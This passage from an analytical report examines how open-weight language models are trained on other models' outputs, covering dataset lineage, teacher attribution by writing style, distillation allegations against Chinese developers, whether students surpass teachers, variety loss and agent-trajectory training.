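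The graph links datasets and has no nodes for the models that wrote the text, so an average depth of nearly three should not be read as three generations of distillation. Li and colleagues point out that a dataset's questions often stay unchanged through many rounds of reuse, while the quality of the answers depends on the teacher model that wrote them. The two most reused mathematics sources are MATH, which feeds directly into 19 other datasets, and GSM8K, which feeds into 14. Both are collections of problems written by people, so many links may pass on human questions without passing on any model's ability.

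The map also misses undisclosed teachers and private datasets, because the agents could find only documented sources. They started from popular datasets, so the search gives little information about obscure ones. Material can also spread without anyone declaring it. A dataset called Caco-1.3M contains about 38% of the problems in Omni-Math, a mathematics test. Its makers never deliberately included the test, but two of the datasets they built on had.

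### Which models wrote the data

The most recent count of which models served as teachers is Voronoi's chart *Open models' training data went from 82% American in 2023* (October 2026). It covers 27 widely used open post-training datasets released from 2023 to 2025. In 2023, American models generated 82% of the rows, most of them from OpenAI's GPT models. In 2024, the teachers were American and European. In 2025, Chinese models, led by DeepSeek and Qwen, generated 98% of the new rows.

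The 98% mostly reflects which teacher models Nvidia chose for one dataset, Nemotron, the largest in the sample. Without it, the Chinese share falls to 88%. Non-Chinese models therefore wrote 2% of all rows but 12% of the rows outside Nemotron, which implies that Nemotron holds roughly five sixths of the total.

Rows are also a poor unit, as Voronoi acknowledges, because a row can be an instruction, a short answer or a long reasoning trace. Guha and colleagues sampled sixteen answers per question for OpenThoughts, so their 1.2 million examples come from only about 75,000 questions. Rows also vary in length. The samples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1 averaged 5,355 tokens, about as much text as 27 answers of 200 tokens. A chart that counted questions or tokens could look quite different. A tally can also count the same trace more than once when one dataset contains another,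 as in the R1 family above.

The number of datasets is a more reliable measure. Nine of the eleven from 2025 contain text distilled from Chinese models. The sample is small, but the datasets described earlier fit the pattern. Hugging Face and Bespoke Labs both published R1 traces that year, and the final OpenThoughts set used QwQ. R1 seems to have become the default teacher for open reasoning data in 2025, as Voronoi concludes.

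None of this covers the private datasets of companies such as Moonshot AI or Google, which matter most for frontier models. The tally also stops in 2025, before the strongest current open models came out.

### Models with a documented teacher

Some developers name the teacher models whose outputs they trained on. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compiles the training histories of public models whose main teacher is on record. The table lists the models that the paper follows through successive stages of training. Some of these models also had other teachers.

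| Main teacher | Teacher's developer | Students |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), AceReason 14B, Skywork-OR1 32B |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba, China | Sky-T1 (7B and 32B) |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu, China | DeepDive (4B and 30B) |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Mistral, France | Merlinite 7B |
| GPT-4o (closed) | OpenAI, United States | OLMo 2 (7B, 13B and 32B), OLMoE |

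The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, switched from a closed American teacher to an open Chinese one for its Olmo models. It used GPT-4o as the main teacher for OLMo 2 and R1 for Olmo 3. Nvidia made AceReason by applying reinforcement learning to a student of R1, and it made Nemotron-Research-1.5B the same way from DeepSeek's smallest student.

Chinese researchers also train on text from American open models. The multi-teacher experiments, run by a team mostly from Xiaomi, used answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to prepare the student. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) quotes a July statement by China's commerce ministry that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises" had distilled Chinese models. Ai2 and Nvidia show that the practice exists in the United States, but two organisations aren't enough to establish that "many"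 do it.

Every student in the table has 32 billion parameters or fewer, compared with R1's 671 billion. The best-documented students of open models are therefore research models and compact reasoning models, well below the frontier. This may reflect which developers publish their training histories more than which ones distil.

### Recognising a teacher from a student's sentences

When a developer doesn't name a teacher, the student's writing may reveal it. Jang and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean university POSTECH, built SCOUT, a method for identifying the teacher from text alone. It looks at sentence structure and ignores subject matter. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B tends to write "Let me try" and "First, let me", while gpt-oss-120b writes clipped phrases such as "Thus answer:" and Llama 3.3 uses headings like "Step 1: Define". Students trained on these models' answers pick up the same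 constructions.

The method works as follows:

1. Give the same prompts (200 in the main tests) to the student and to each candidate teacher, and keep the first 2,000 characters of every answer.
2. Replace each word with its part of speech, so that "Let me try" becomes verb, pronoun, verb.
3. Count every run of three, four or five tags, punctuation included.
4. Average the counts for each candidate to get its profile, and drop the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least between candidates.
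5. Measure how far each of the student's answers is from each profile.

The raw distances can mislead, because some candidates write in a generic way that is close to everybody. SCOUT therefore compares the student's distance from a candidate with the distances of the other candidates from it. If δᵢ is the student's distance from a candidate on prompt i, μᵢ is the other candidates' average distance from it on that prompt, and σ is the spread of those distances over all N prompts, the score is

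Z = (1/N) Σᵢ (δᵢ − μᵢ) / σ

SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student's average distance from candidate A is 0.40, while the other candidates average 0.55 from A with a spread of 0.05. The student's score for A is −3. The student is slightly closer to candidate B, at 0.38, but the other candidates average 0.40 from B with a spread of 0.04, so its score for B is only −0.5. SCOUT therefore picks A. If the two lowest scores are too close together, it can return no match.

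The main test of SCOUT used twelve public models that others had made by further training DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B students of R1. Ten had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training with no new text from R1, and two had been trained on more of R1's answers. SCOUT traced all twelve to R1 from among ten candidate sources, on two sets of mathematics prompts and two sets of conversational prompts. It also attributed DeepSeek's two students to R1, but not the Qwen models they started from. An earlier classifier that used similar patterns got nine of the twelve right on mathematics and one on conversation.

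R1's style persists through a good deal of reinforcement learning, probably because that training uses the student's own text and gives little incentive to change its phrasing. However, the result on conversation is sensitive to the share of patterns the researchers dropped. Raising it from 15% to 25% cut correct attributions on one of the two conversational sets from twelve to one, but made no difference on mathematics.

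SCOUT is also better at identifying a model's family than its particular parent. The researchers took seven models trained on R1's text and, when testing each one, added the other six to the list of candidates. SCOUT then picked R1 for only one of the seven, down from all seven with the original list. An investigator who finds R1's style in a new model can't tell from that style whether the developer used R1, another model trained on R1's text, or a dataset someone else had published.

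Fine-tuning a student on a second teacher's answers hides the first teacher from SCOUT. Jang and colleagues took small students that had learned from one teacher and fine-tuned them on 800 answers from another. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 16 of 36 cases after 40 answers and in all 36 after 200. In a separate run with 1,000 answers, they removed the new teacher from the list of candidates to test whether SCOUT would identify the old one. It did so in 6 of 18 cases, no better than guessing. These students had originally learned from only about a thousand answers, so a more heavily distilled model might keep its first teacher's style for longer. But if a developer distils from an open model and then fine-tunes on text from elsewhere, SCOUT may not be able to identify the open model.

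For the same reason, it would be hard to use SCOUT to settle the best-known dispute about R1, which is whether it learned from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's last large round of fine-tuning used text from its own models, which could have hidden any style R1 had picked up earlier.

### How much began in closed models

If open models owe much of their ability to closed ones, the spread described above is partly an indirect spread of GPT and Claude. Accusations that open models were distilled from closed ones began with DeepSeek's R1. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Microsoft's security researchers saw people thought to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges only that some web pages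 in its pretraining data contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

Anthropic quantified the practice in February 2026, in a report that Fox News obtained first. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, about twenty times the number of samples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. Google and OpenAI have complained of similar activity, according to *The AI Cold War?* (Desmarais, 2026). The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much ability the companies' models gained from Claude, because developers discard many of the answers they collect, and an exchange can also be a test question, a grading request or ordinary help with programming. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the two, which only the accused companies could do for their own models.

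The US government went further in September. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies allege that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

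The volume alone can't establish the claim about a critical core. DeepSeek trained the models it distilled from R1 on 4.3 billion tokens, so billions of tokens are plenty for fine-tuning a model, but they are a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion on which it pretrained V3. American models could therefore have supplied most of a company's fine-tuning data and almost none of its pretraining data. How much that matters depends on how much fine-tuning adds, which is what Lambert, Millidge and Epoch AI were trying to estimate.

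Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of them came out after R1's release in January 2025. Two, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September of that year, so the original R1 cannot have learned from either. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then most of the list is irrelevant to how the original R1 learned to reason. R1-Zero is evidence that much of that ability came from reinforcement learning, even if its base model had seen those web pages.

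A more recent case is Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model through distillation, while backing open-weight models in general (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). In the September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released K3 in July. Those few weeks were enough to add Fable 5's answers to a late round of fine-tuning, but not to build a model around them. The allegation could therefore be true even if Lambert is right that K3 came too early to gain much from Fable 5.

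Moonshot's alleged sources also include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Training on its text would be the same practice as Ai2's training on text from R1. Because the list includes gpt-oss-20b alongside Claude and GPT-5, it can't be used as a tally of text taken from closed models.

China rejects the allegations. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common technique, accused the United States of double standards and promised countermeasures if it acts against Chinese companies. Defending distillation as normal does not show that Chinese companies followed the terms of the services they used.

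Chinese researchers' own documents are less open to dispute. In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government records. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They then refined and scored the material and trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to draw up plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and training a smaller model to organise such work. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they contain no instruction to distil American models.

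The review shows that Chinese developers have trained on text from American models and that the practice has moved from universities into industry. But the papers it describes concern particular skills and mostly smaller models, and they don't show what data flagship models such as Kimi K3 were trained on. The review also can't show what share of developers follow the practice, because its documents were chosen for mentioning it.

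There is good evidence that some text from closed models was used to train open ones, but the evidence on how much difference it made is weak. When Alibaba trains a Qwen model partly on GPT-4o's answers, publishes the weights, and others then train on Qwen's text, some of their gains may come from GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI never published. An assessment of GPT-4o that considered only OpenAI's own customers would miss those successors too.

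## Whether students can match or pass their teachers

Many successors train on text from open models, but capability builds up over generations only if some students surpass their teachers. Imitation alone would lower capability with each generation. DeepSeek's 32B student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, which is 91% of R1's score. If each later student also reached 91% of its teacher's score, the third generation of students would score about 60%. Any gain over the teacher has to come from something besides copying, such as a checker, a second teacher, a better base model or the student's own practice.

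### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek directly compared distillation with reinforcement learning. It trained the 32B Qwen2.5 base model without a teacher, running reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on problems in mathematics, code and science. The table compares this model's results, as reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, with those of the student trained on R1's traces and of QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's early reasoning model of the same size. "Vote" is the score when the model answers each problem 64 times and submits its most common answer.

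| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME, vote | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned on R1's traces | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 60.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |

Reinforcement learning brought the base model level with Alibaba's model, and distillation took it well past both. But the distilled student also benefited greatly from reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek had already run on the much larger R1. The result suggests that reinforcement learning is more productive on a large model, whose answers can then train small ones. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. It gave the students no reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, though it thought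 this could help them substantially, so neither Qwen row shows what a small model can do with both distillation and reinforcement learning.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether each method changes which problems a model can solve at all. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

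pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

Training can raise a model's score on single attempts while lowering its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), one model solves two problems 90% of the time and a third 0.3% of the time, while another solves all three half the time. The first model has the higher average on single attempts, 60% to 50%, but with 256 attempts per problem it averages about 85% and the second nearly 100%.

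Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better on single attempts, but their base models passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32B base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the team read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7B student beat its base model at every number of attempts, though it was the only model distilled from R1 in the comparison.

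Kim and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning can make a model worse at hard problems. If all of the model's attempts at a problem fail, it learns nothing from that problem, while updates from easier problems may make correct answers to it even rarer. They looked at 18 test problems that a 1.5B base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model failed every attempt at three of them.

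Kim and colleagues also doubt that distillation always widens what a student can solve. DeepSeek's 1.5B student solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 attempts. Its base model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512 attempts. Kim and colleagues then trained their own student from the same base, using QwQ's answers to questions that the base could already sometimes solve. It improved from 60% to 68% on single attempts at MATH-500, but the advantage disappeared as attempts increased. They concluded that distillation widens a student's range only when it brings new knowledge. That conclusion seems too strong. DeepSeek's student learned from about 800,000 examples and theirs from at most 30,000, which could explain part of the difference.

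### Whether practice can teach something new

Several later experiments show that reinforcement learning can sometimes take a model beyond its base model's abilities, so a new generation does not always depend on its teachers for anything new. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a 4B Qwen model puzzles in an invented programming language. The model solved none of them in 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reward. The team then rewarded the model for each test case its program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps after the switch, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. In other tests, models trained this way handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar tasks, but did poorly on tasks that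 needed a different kind of solution.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, a setting where they could check every step. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts, because it had learned valid shortcuts that combined several rules.

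Results from public models are less dramatic. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from, some of which were students of R1. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or answering correctly more often. Solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of those successes held up. Eighteen of the 20 models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to frontier models.

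The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a tentative consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities the base model already has, but may unlock new ones near the limit of its competence. The experiments fit this reasonably well. Sun and colleagues needed partial credit to get their model to that limit, and a teacher's traces could do the same.

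A student that is more reliable than its teacher could also pass it on long tasks, even if it can't do any single step that the teacher couldn't. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a task of 20 independent steps 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time.

### What lets a student pass its teacher

The simplest way for a student to pass its teacher is to train only on the teacher's correct answers. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, but solved 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. A developer can sample 64 answers to each problem and use a checker to keep the correct ones. The checker adds information about which answers are right, so the student can train on good examples for some problems that R1 usually gets wrong.

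DeepSeek used this method while training R1 itself. It fine-tuned on filtered answers from an earlier checkpoint, and the score on hard LiveCodeBench problems rose from 30.4% to 33.2%. The score on medium problems didn't improve.

A model gains little from repeatedly training on its own correct answers. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5B base model this way, its score rose from 64.0% to 74.7% on the training questions but only from 62.6% to 63.4% on the test. Training on correct answers from a version of the same model that had been through reinforcement learning raised the test score to 74.2%, just short of the teacher's 74.8%.

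Abdulsalam and colleagues found a likely reason for the limit. Fine-tuning on successful attempts teaches the student to copy everything in them, including invalid steps that happened not to make the answer wrong. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, so it can discourage steps that are more common in failures.

Better training questions can also help students match or pass their teachers. *Ask to Distill* (2026) describes training a model to write questions suited to a particular student and teacher. One student trained on these questions with on-policy distillation scored about 35% on LiveCodeBench, slightly above its teacher's 33.7%.

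A developer can also train one student from several teachers. A student that learns mathematics from one model and programming from another can beat both on average without beating either at its own speciality. In Xiaomi's multi-teacher experiments, the student matched or slightly passed its specialist teachers on most tests, which shows that a student can learn several skills with little loss in performance.

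A student with a better base model may need little help from its teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that, in pretraining, teachers that were smaller than the student or had trained on less text could still improve it. Making the teacher stronger sometimes made the student worse. If this holds more widely, an old open model can help improve a successor that is already more capable, which compounding would require.

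Finally, developers can train the student with reinforcement learning after distillation. Large models are now usually trained in this order, including a recent American model whose developer named one of its teachers.

### Inkling and Kimi K2.5

Thinking Machines released its first large open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. After pretraining, the company fine-tuned it on synthetic data from open-weight models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places this fine-tuning in the final training phase. It came at the start of that phase and used a small fraction of the computation. Most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts.

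Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares the result with K2.5 and its successor, K2.6. In the table, Terminal Bench tests command-line work, SWE-bench Pro tests software engineering, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard academic questions. SimpleQA Verified tests factual recall, and IFBench tests how well a model follows instructions. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
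|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 63.8 | 51.3 | 71.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.3 | 50.7 | 58.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.2 | 87.9 | 91.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 46.0 | 50.2 | 54.0 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 43.9 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| IFBench | 79.8 | 70.2 | 76.0 |

Inkling clearly passed K2.5 on Terminal Bench and IFBench. The two were level on GPQA Diamond, where the 0.7-point gap amounts to between one and two of the 198 questions. K2.5 did better on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. So a student can pass a teacher on some tests, although these scores don't show how much K2.5 contributed to Inkling.

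Inkling had other teachers, which Thinking Machines didn't name. It also had a different base model, which the company had pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Moonshot built K2.5 by training its earlier Kimi K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. Inkling uses 41 billion parameters for each token, compared with 32 billion for K2.5. Inkling then went through reinforcement learning, during which its reasoning scores rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of training.

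The tests weren't identical either. Thinking Machines ran Inkling on Terminal Bench with its own harness, the software through which a model acts, but used other developers' reported scores where it could. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, cautions that small gaps between such results are hard to interpret. The harness could account for part of the 12.5-point gap, though probably not all of it.

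To measure what the teachers contributed, Thinking Machines would have to train the same base model with and without the teachers' traces, then give both versions the same reinforcement learning. The published scores are consistent with either a small or a large final difference between the two. The difference could be small even if the traces saved a great deal of computation early in training, or large if the version without them never learned to solve the harder tasks.

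Inkling also shows that passing a teacher doesn't necessarily raise the frontier. K2.6 was already ahead of it on four of the six tests, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 82.7% on Terminal Bench. Thinking Machines judged that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company suggests using the smaller Inkling-Small to generate synthetic data, so that model may still help to train others.

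### Where the gains run out

A small student can't absorb everything a large teacher knows, and the gap is widest for facts. Inkling-Small, which uses 12 billion parameters per token, scored 88.3% on GPQA Diamond, slightly above Inkling, but only 20.9% on SimpleQA Verified, less than half of Inkling's score. The two models had the same kind of post-training, and Inkling-Small had better pretraining data.

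A different problem for large students is that a teacher may have less to add. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on translation, summarisation and science questions. The advantage of distillation shrank with larger students and with more training data. Developers near the frontier have large students and plenty of data, so these results favour the view that distillation mainly helps developers who are behind.

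The top model on a leaderboard is also not necessarily the best teacher. In the OpenThoughts experiments, QwQ was a better teacher than the stronger R1 in code as well as mathematics, with an average advantage of 1.9 points in code. By contrast, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that stronger teachers produced better or comparable students on a set of varied reasoning tasks. It attributes some of the disagreement to experiments that kept only the problems both teachers had solved. Because the largest teacher had solved more problems, this filter removed 12.7% of its examples but only 4.8% of the smallest teacher's, which put the stronger teacher at a disadvantage. That explanation doesn't seem to fit OpenThoughts, which didn't filter its answers.

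The best teacher may depend on the student. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) proposes sampling several correct answers and choosing the one that best suits the student. Either way, a stronger release doesn't automatically improve the next generation's training data, and an older model can remain the best teacher long after newer ones have surpassed it.

A student that has nearly caught up with its teacher on a popular mathematics test may be much further behind in subjects its training data barely covered. In Yang's study, five of the starting models got 85% to 91% of their finished answers right on MATH-500, but only 21% to 56% on a set of physics problems.

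Leaked test questions cause a similar problem. If a student would otherwise score 50% on a test, but a tenth of the questions are in its training data and it answers all of those correctly, it will score 55%, enough to appear to pass a teacher that scores 52%. Questions can leak unintentionally, as with the dataset that inherited more than a third of Omni-Math from its sources. New tests help avoid this problem. DeepSeek tested R1 on AIME 2025, a contest held after R1's release, and R1 solved 75% of the problems, not far below its score on the 2024 contest.

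### Losing variety

Repeated training on model text can also remove rare material. Suppose a proof technique appears in 1% of a model's answers, and the next model learns from only 200 of those answers. There is a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that none of the 200 contains the technique. In that case the next model cannot learn it, and neither can any later model trained only on that model's text. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for this process, in which common patterns replace rare ones over many generations and errors can accumulate.

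A bell curve gives a simple mathematical version. Draw n samples from it, fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, draw n samples from the new curve, and repeat. The expected variance after g rounds is

σ²(1 − 1/n)^g

where σ² is the original variance. With 100 samples per round, only 37% of the variance remains on average after 100 rounds.

This result depends on training each round only on the previous round's samples, without selecting better ones or correcting bad ones. Developers mostly avoid these conditions. R1's students, for example, started from base models pretrained on enormous amounts of other text. They then learned from about 800,000 examples, far too many to leave out by chance a technique that the teacher uses 1% of the time, and DeepSeek had checked the reasoning answers against known solutions. Model collapse in the strict sense is therefore unlikely over a few generations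 of filtered distillation.

Filtering doesn't fully protect variety, though. A checker that tests only the final answer will pass a hundred copies of a standard proof and do nothing to preserve an unusual one. When Kim and colleagues trained their own student on QwQ's correct answers, it became more accurate but failed in all 256 attempts at seven of the 18 problems that the base model had rarely solved. In one of Yue and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

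Each of these experiments covers a single round of training. If developers repeat the process without adding new problems or independent data, later models might become very reliable on familiar problems and gradually lose the ability to find unusual solutions. Mixing several teachers or rewarding varied answers could slow this loss. Developers who rely on standard benchmarks would be slow to notice it, because most benchmarks report only single attempts.

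### How far behind open models are

If capability compounded through open models faster than closed developers could improve their own, open models should eventually match or overtake closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. For each open model, Raschka looked back from the day its weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

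| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

A closed model had reached each score first, so none of these releases advanced the public frontier. The lag fell from R1 to K3 and again to K3.1 Pro, which may mean that Chinese developers are catching up. But Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. Open developers have not all reached the same level, even with strong open teachers available.

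The exact figures depend on when closed developers release models. Suppose closed models scored 330 in January and 350 in April. An open model released in May would be about four months behind if it scored 330, but only about one month behind if it scored 331, because the April model would be the first to match it. The lag also grows until a successor is released. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

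Even a precise measurement of the lag couldn't show whether gains compound. If text from open models helped open and closed developers equally, both would advance faster and the lag might not change. The abilities that anyone can download can also keep increasing while the lag stays constant, and that increase is what matters for the total risk in the example of models A to E. If the lag does shrink, the cause could be better open teachers, more text from closed models, more chips or better research, and the lag alone wouldn't show which.

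## Whether the ability to do AI research spreads the same way

The ability to do AI research matters more for compounding than skill at contest mathematics, because a model good at research can help build a better model. But most of the evidence on distillation comes from mathematics and short programming problems, in which the student model writes one answer and a program checks it. Research takes much longer and gives less clear feedback. For example, someone trying to make a small model better at medical questions has to choose between collecting more data, filtering the existing data and changing the training method. They write the code, wait hours for a training run, and perhaps find that the score rose by one point, which could be noise. Then they have to decide what to try next.

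An open model could contribute to other developers' research by two routes. In the data route, developers train a student on records of the open model doing research, so the student learns to do research too. In the labour route, the open model does part of the work of building the next model, such as writing its code, training environments and graders. The next model's training data may then contain none of the open model's text.

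### Training agents on an open model's work

A model working as an agent produces a trajectory, a record of its reasoning and commands alternating with the computer's replies. Developers fine-tune on trajectories much as DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces, except that the student learns to predict only what the teacher wrote, not the computer's replies. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that exposure bias is a problem here too, because the training covers only situations the teacher encountered.

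In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, the follow-up to the OpenThoughts experiments, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to agents. They ran more than 100 controlled experiments, most with 10,000 trajectories and a Qwen3-8B student. They then collected 100,000 trajectories from GLM-4.7, an open-weight Zhipu model, and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on them. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed before and after fine-tuning, with each model run in whichever of two harnesses suited it better.

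| Test | Subject | Qwen3-32B | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 29.1 | 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 7.5 | 26.2 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 28.9 | 32.4 |
| BFCL-Parity | Calling software functions | 68.3 | 85.9 |
| MedAgentBench | Medical tasks | 6.8 | 47.8 |
| GAIA-127 | General assistance | 9.7 | 23.6 |
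| FinanceAgent-Terminal | Financial analysis | 9.3 | 44.0 |
| Average | | 22.8 | 44.8 |

The team did not use the last five tests while developing the recipe, so the student's new skills extend well beyond the tasks the team targeted. Some of the gain probably came from learning to operate the harness, since a model that scores 7% on medical tasks may know the medicine but fail to issue valid commands. None of the seven tests measures AI research, although Terminal-Bench includes some machine-learning tasks.

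Open models were also the best teachers. Raoof and colleagues compared GPT-5.3-Codex, a closed OpenAI model, with four open models from Zhipu and Moonshot. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five on the tests, but its students averaged 11.9%, compared with 16.5% to 18.6% for the open models' students. This may be because OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning. A developer who wants agent trajectories seems to lose little by using open teachers.

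Fine-tuning on the trajectories also made reinforcement learning more effective. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average on three tests from 2.7% to 3.6% when applied directly, and from 15.1% to 21.7% when the model had first been fine-tuned on GLM-4.7's trajectories. The second run used 24 GPUs for about 46 hours, which would cost roughly $2,200 at $2 per GPU-hour. Reinforcement learning can go further with a better starting point. *Tmax* (2026) describes a 9B model that reached 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after reinforcement learning on cheaply generated tasks. It scored higher than the fine-tuned 32B model, though the two projects started from different base models.

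Other recent agent datasets also use open teachers. *Terminal-World* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to work through terminal tasks with a written guideline for each one, then removed the guidelines before training. The student therefore learned to do the tasks without that help, which gives it a way to surpass its teacher. *Gym-Anything* (2026) used Kimi K2.5 to attempt 10,000 tasks in ordinary software up to four times each, then trained a student with 2 billion parameters on the resulting set of about 2,000 successful trajectories.

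*ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that training on agent trajectories alone produced worse agents than training on a mix of trajectories and general instruction data. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) proposes judging trajectories before training by how closely the agent's actions follow the feedback it gets. Acting on feedback is a large part of research, so a teacher model that does it well on ordinary computer tasks might also pass on skills that are useful for experiments.

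### Training students on research itself

*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) came closer to testing the data route for research. The researchers had GPT-5 propose 1,000 machine-learning topics and, for each, write a task with a real dataset, a simple working program and a script to score it. After automatic debugging, 555 tasks ran properly. GPT-5 then tried to beat the simple program up to 256 times per task, and succeeded at least once on 360 tasks. The researchers kept about 17,000 of the 34,000 trajectories and used them to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

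On MLGym, a set of tasks in which a model improves a given program, the students' scores rose by 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9% respectively. On MLAgentBench, which uses different code and scoring, the 14B model's score rose from 0.126 to 0.420. Before training, the models mostly failed by repeating ineffective edits until they ran out of attempts. After training, they mostly stopped doing this, and their most common failure was submitting results in the wrong format.

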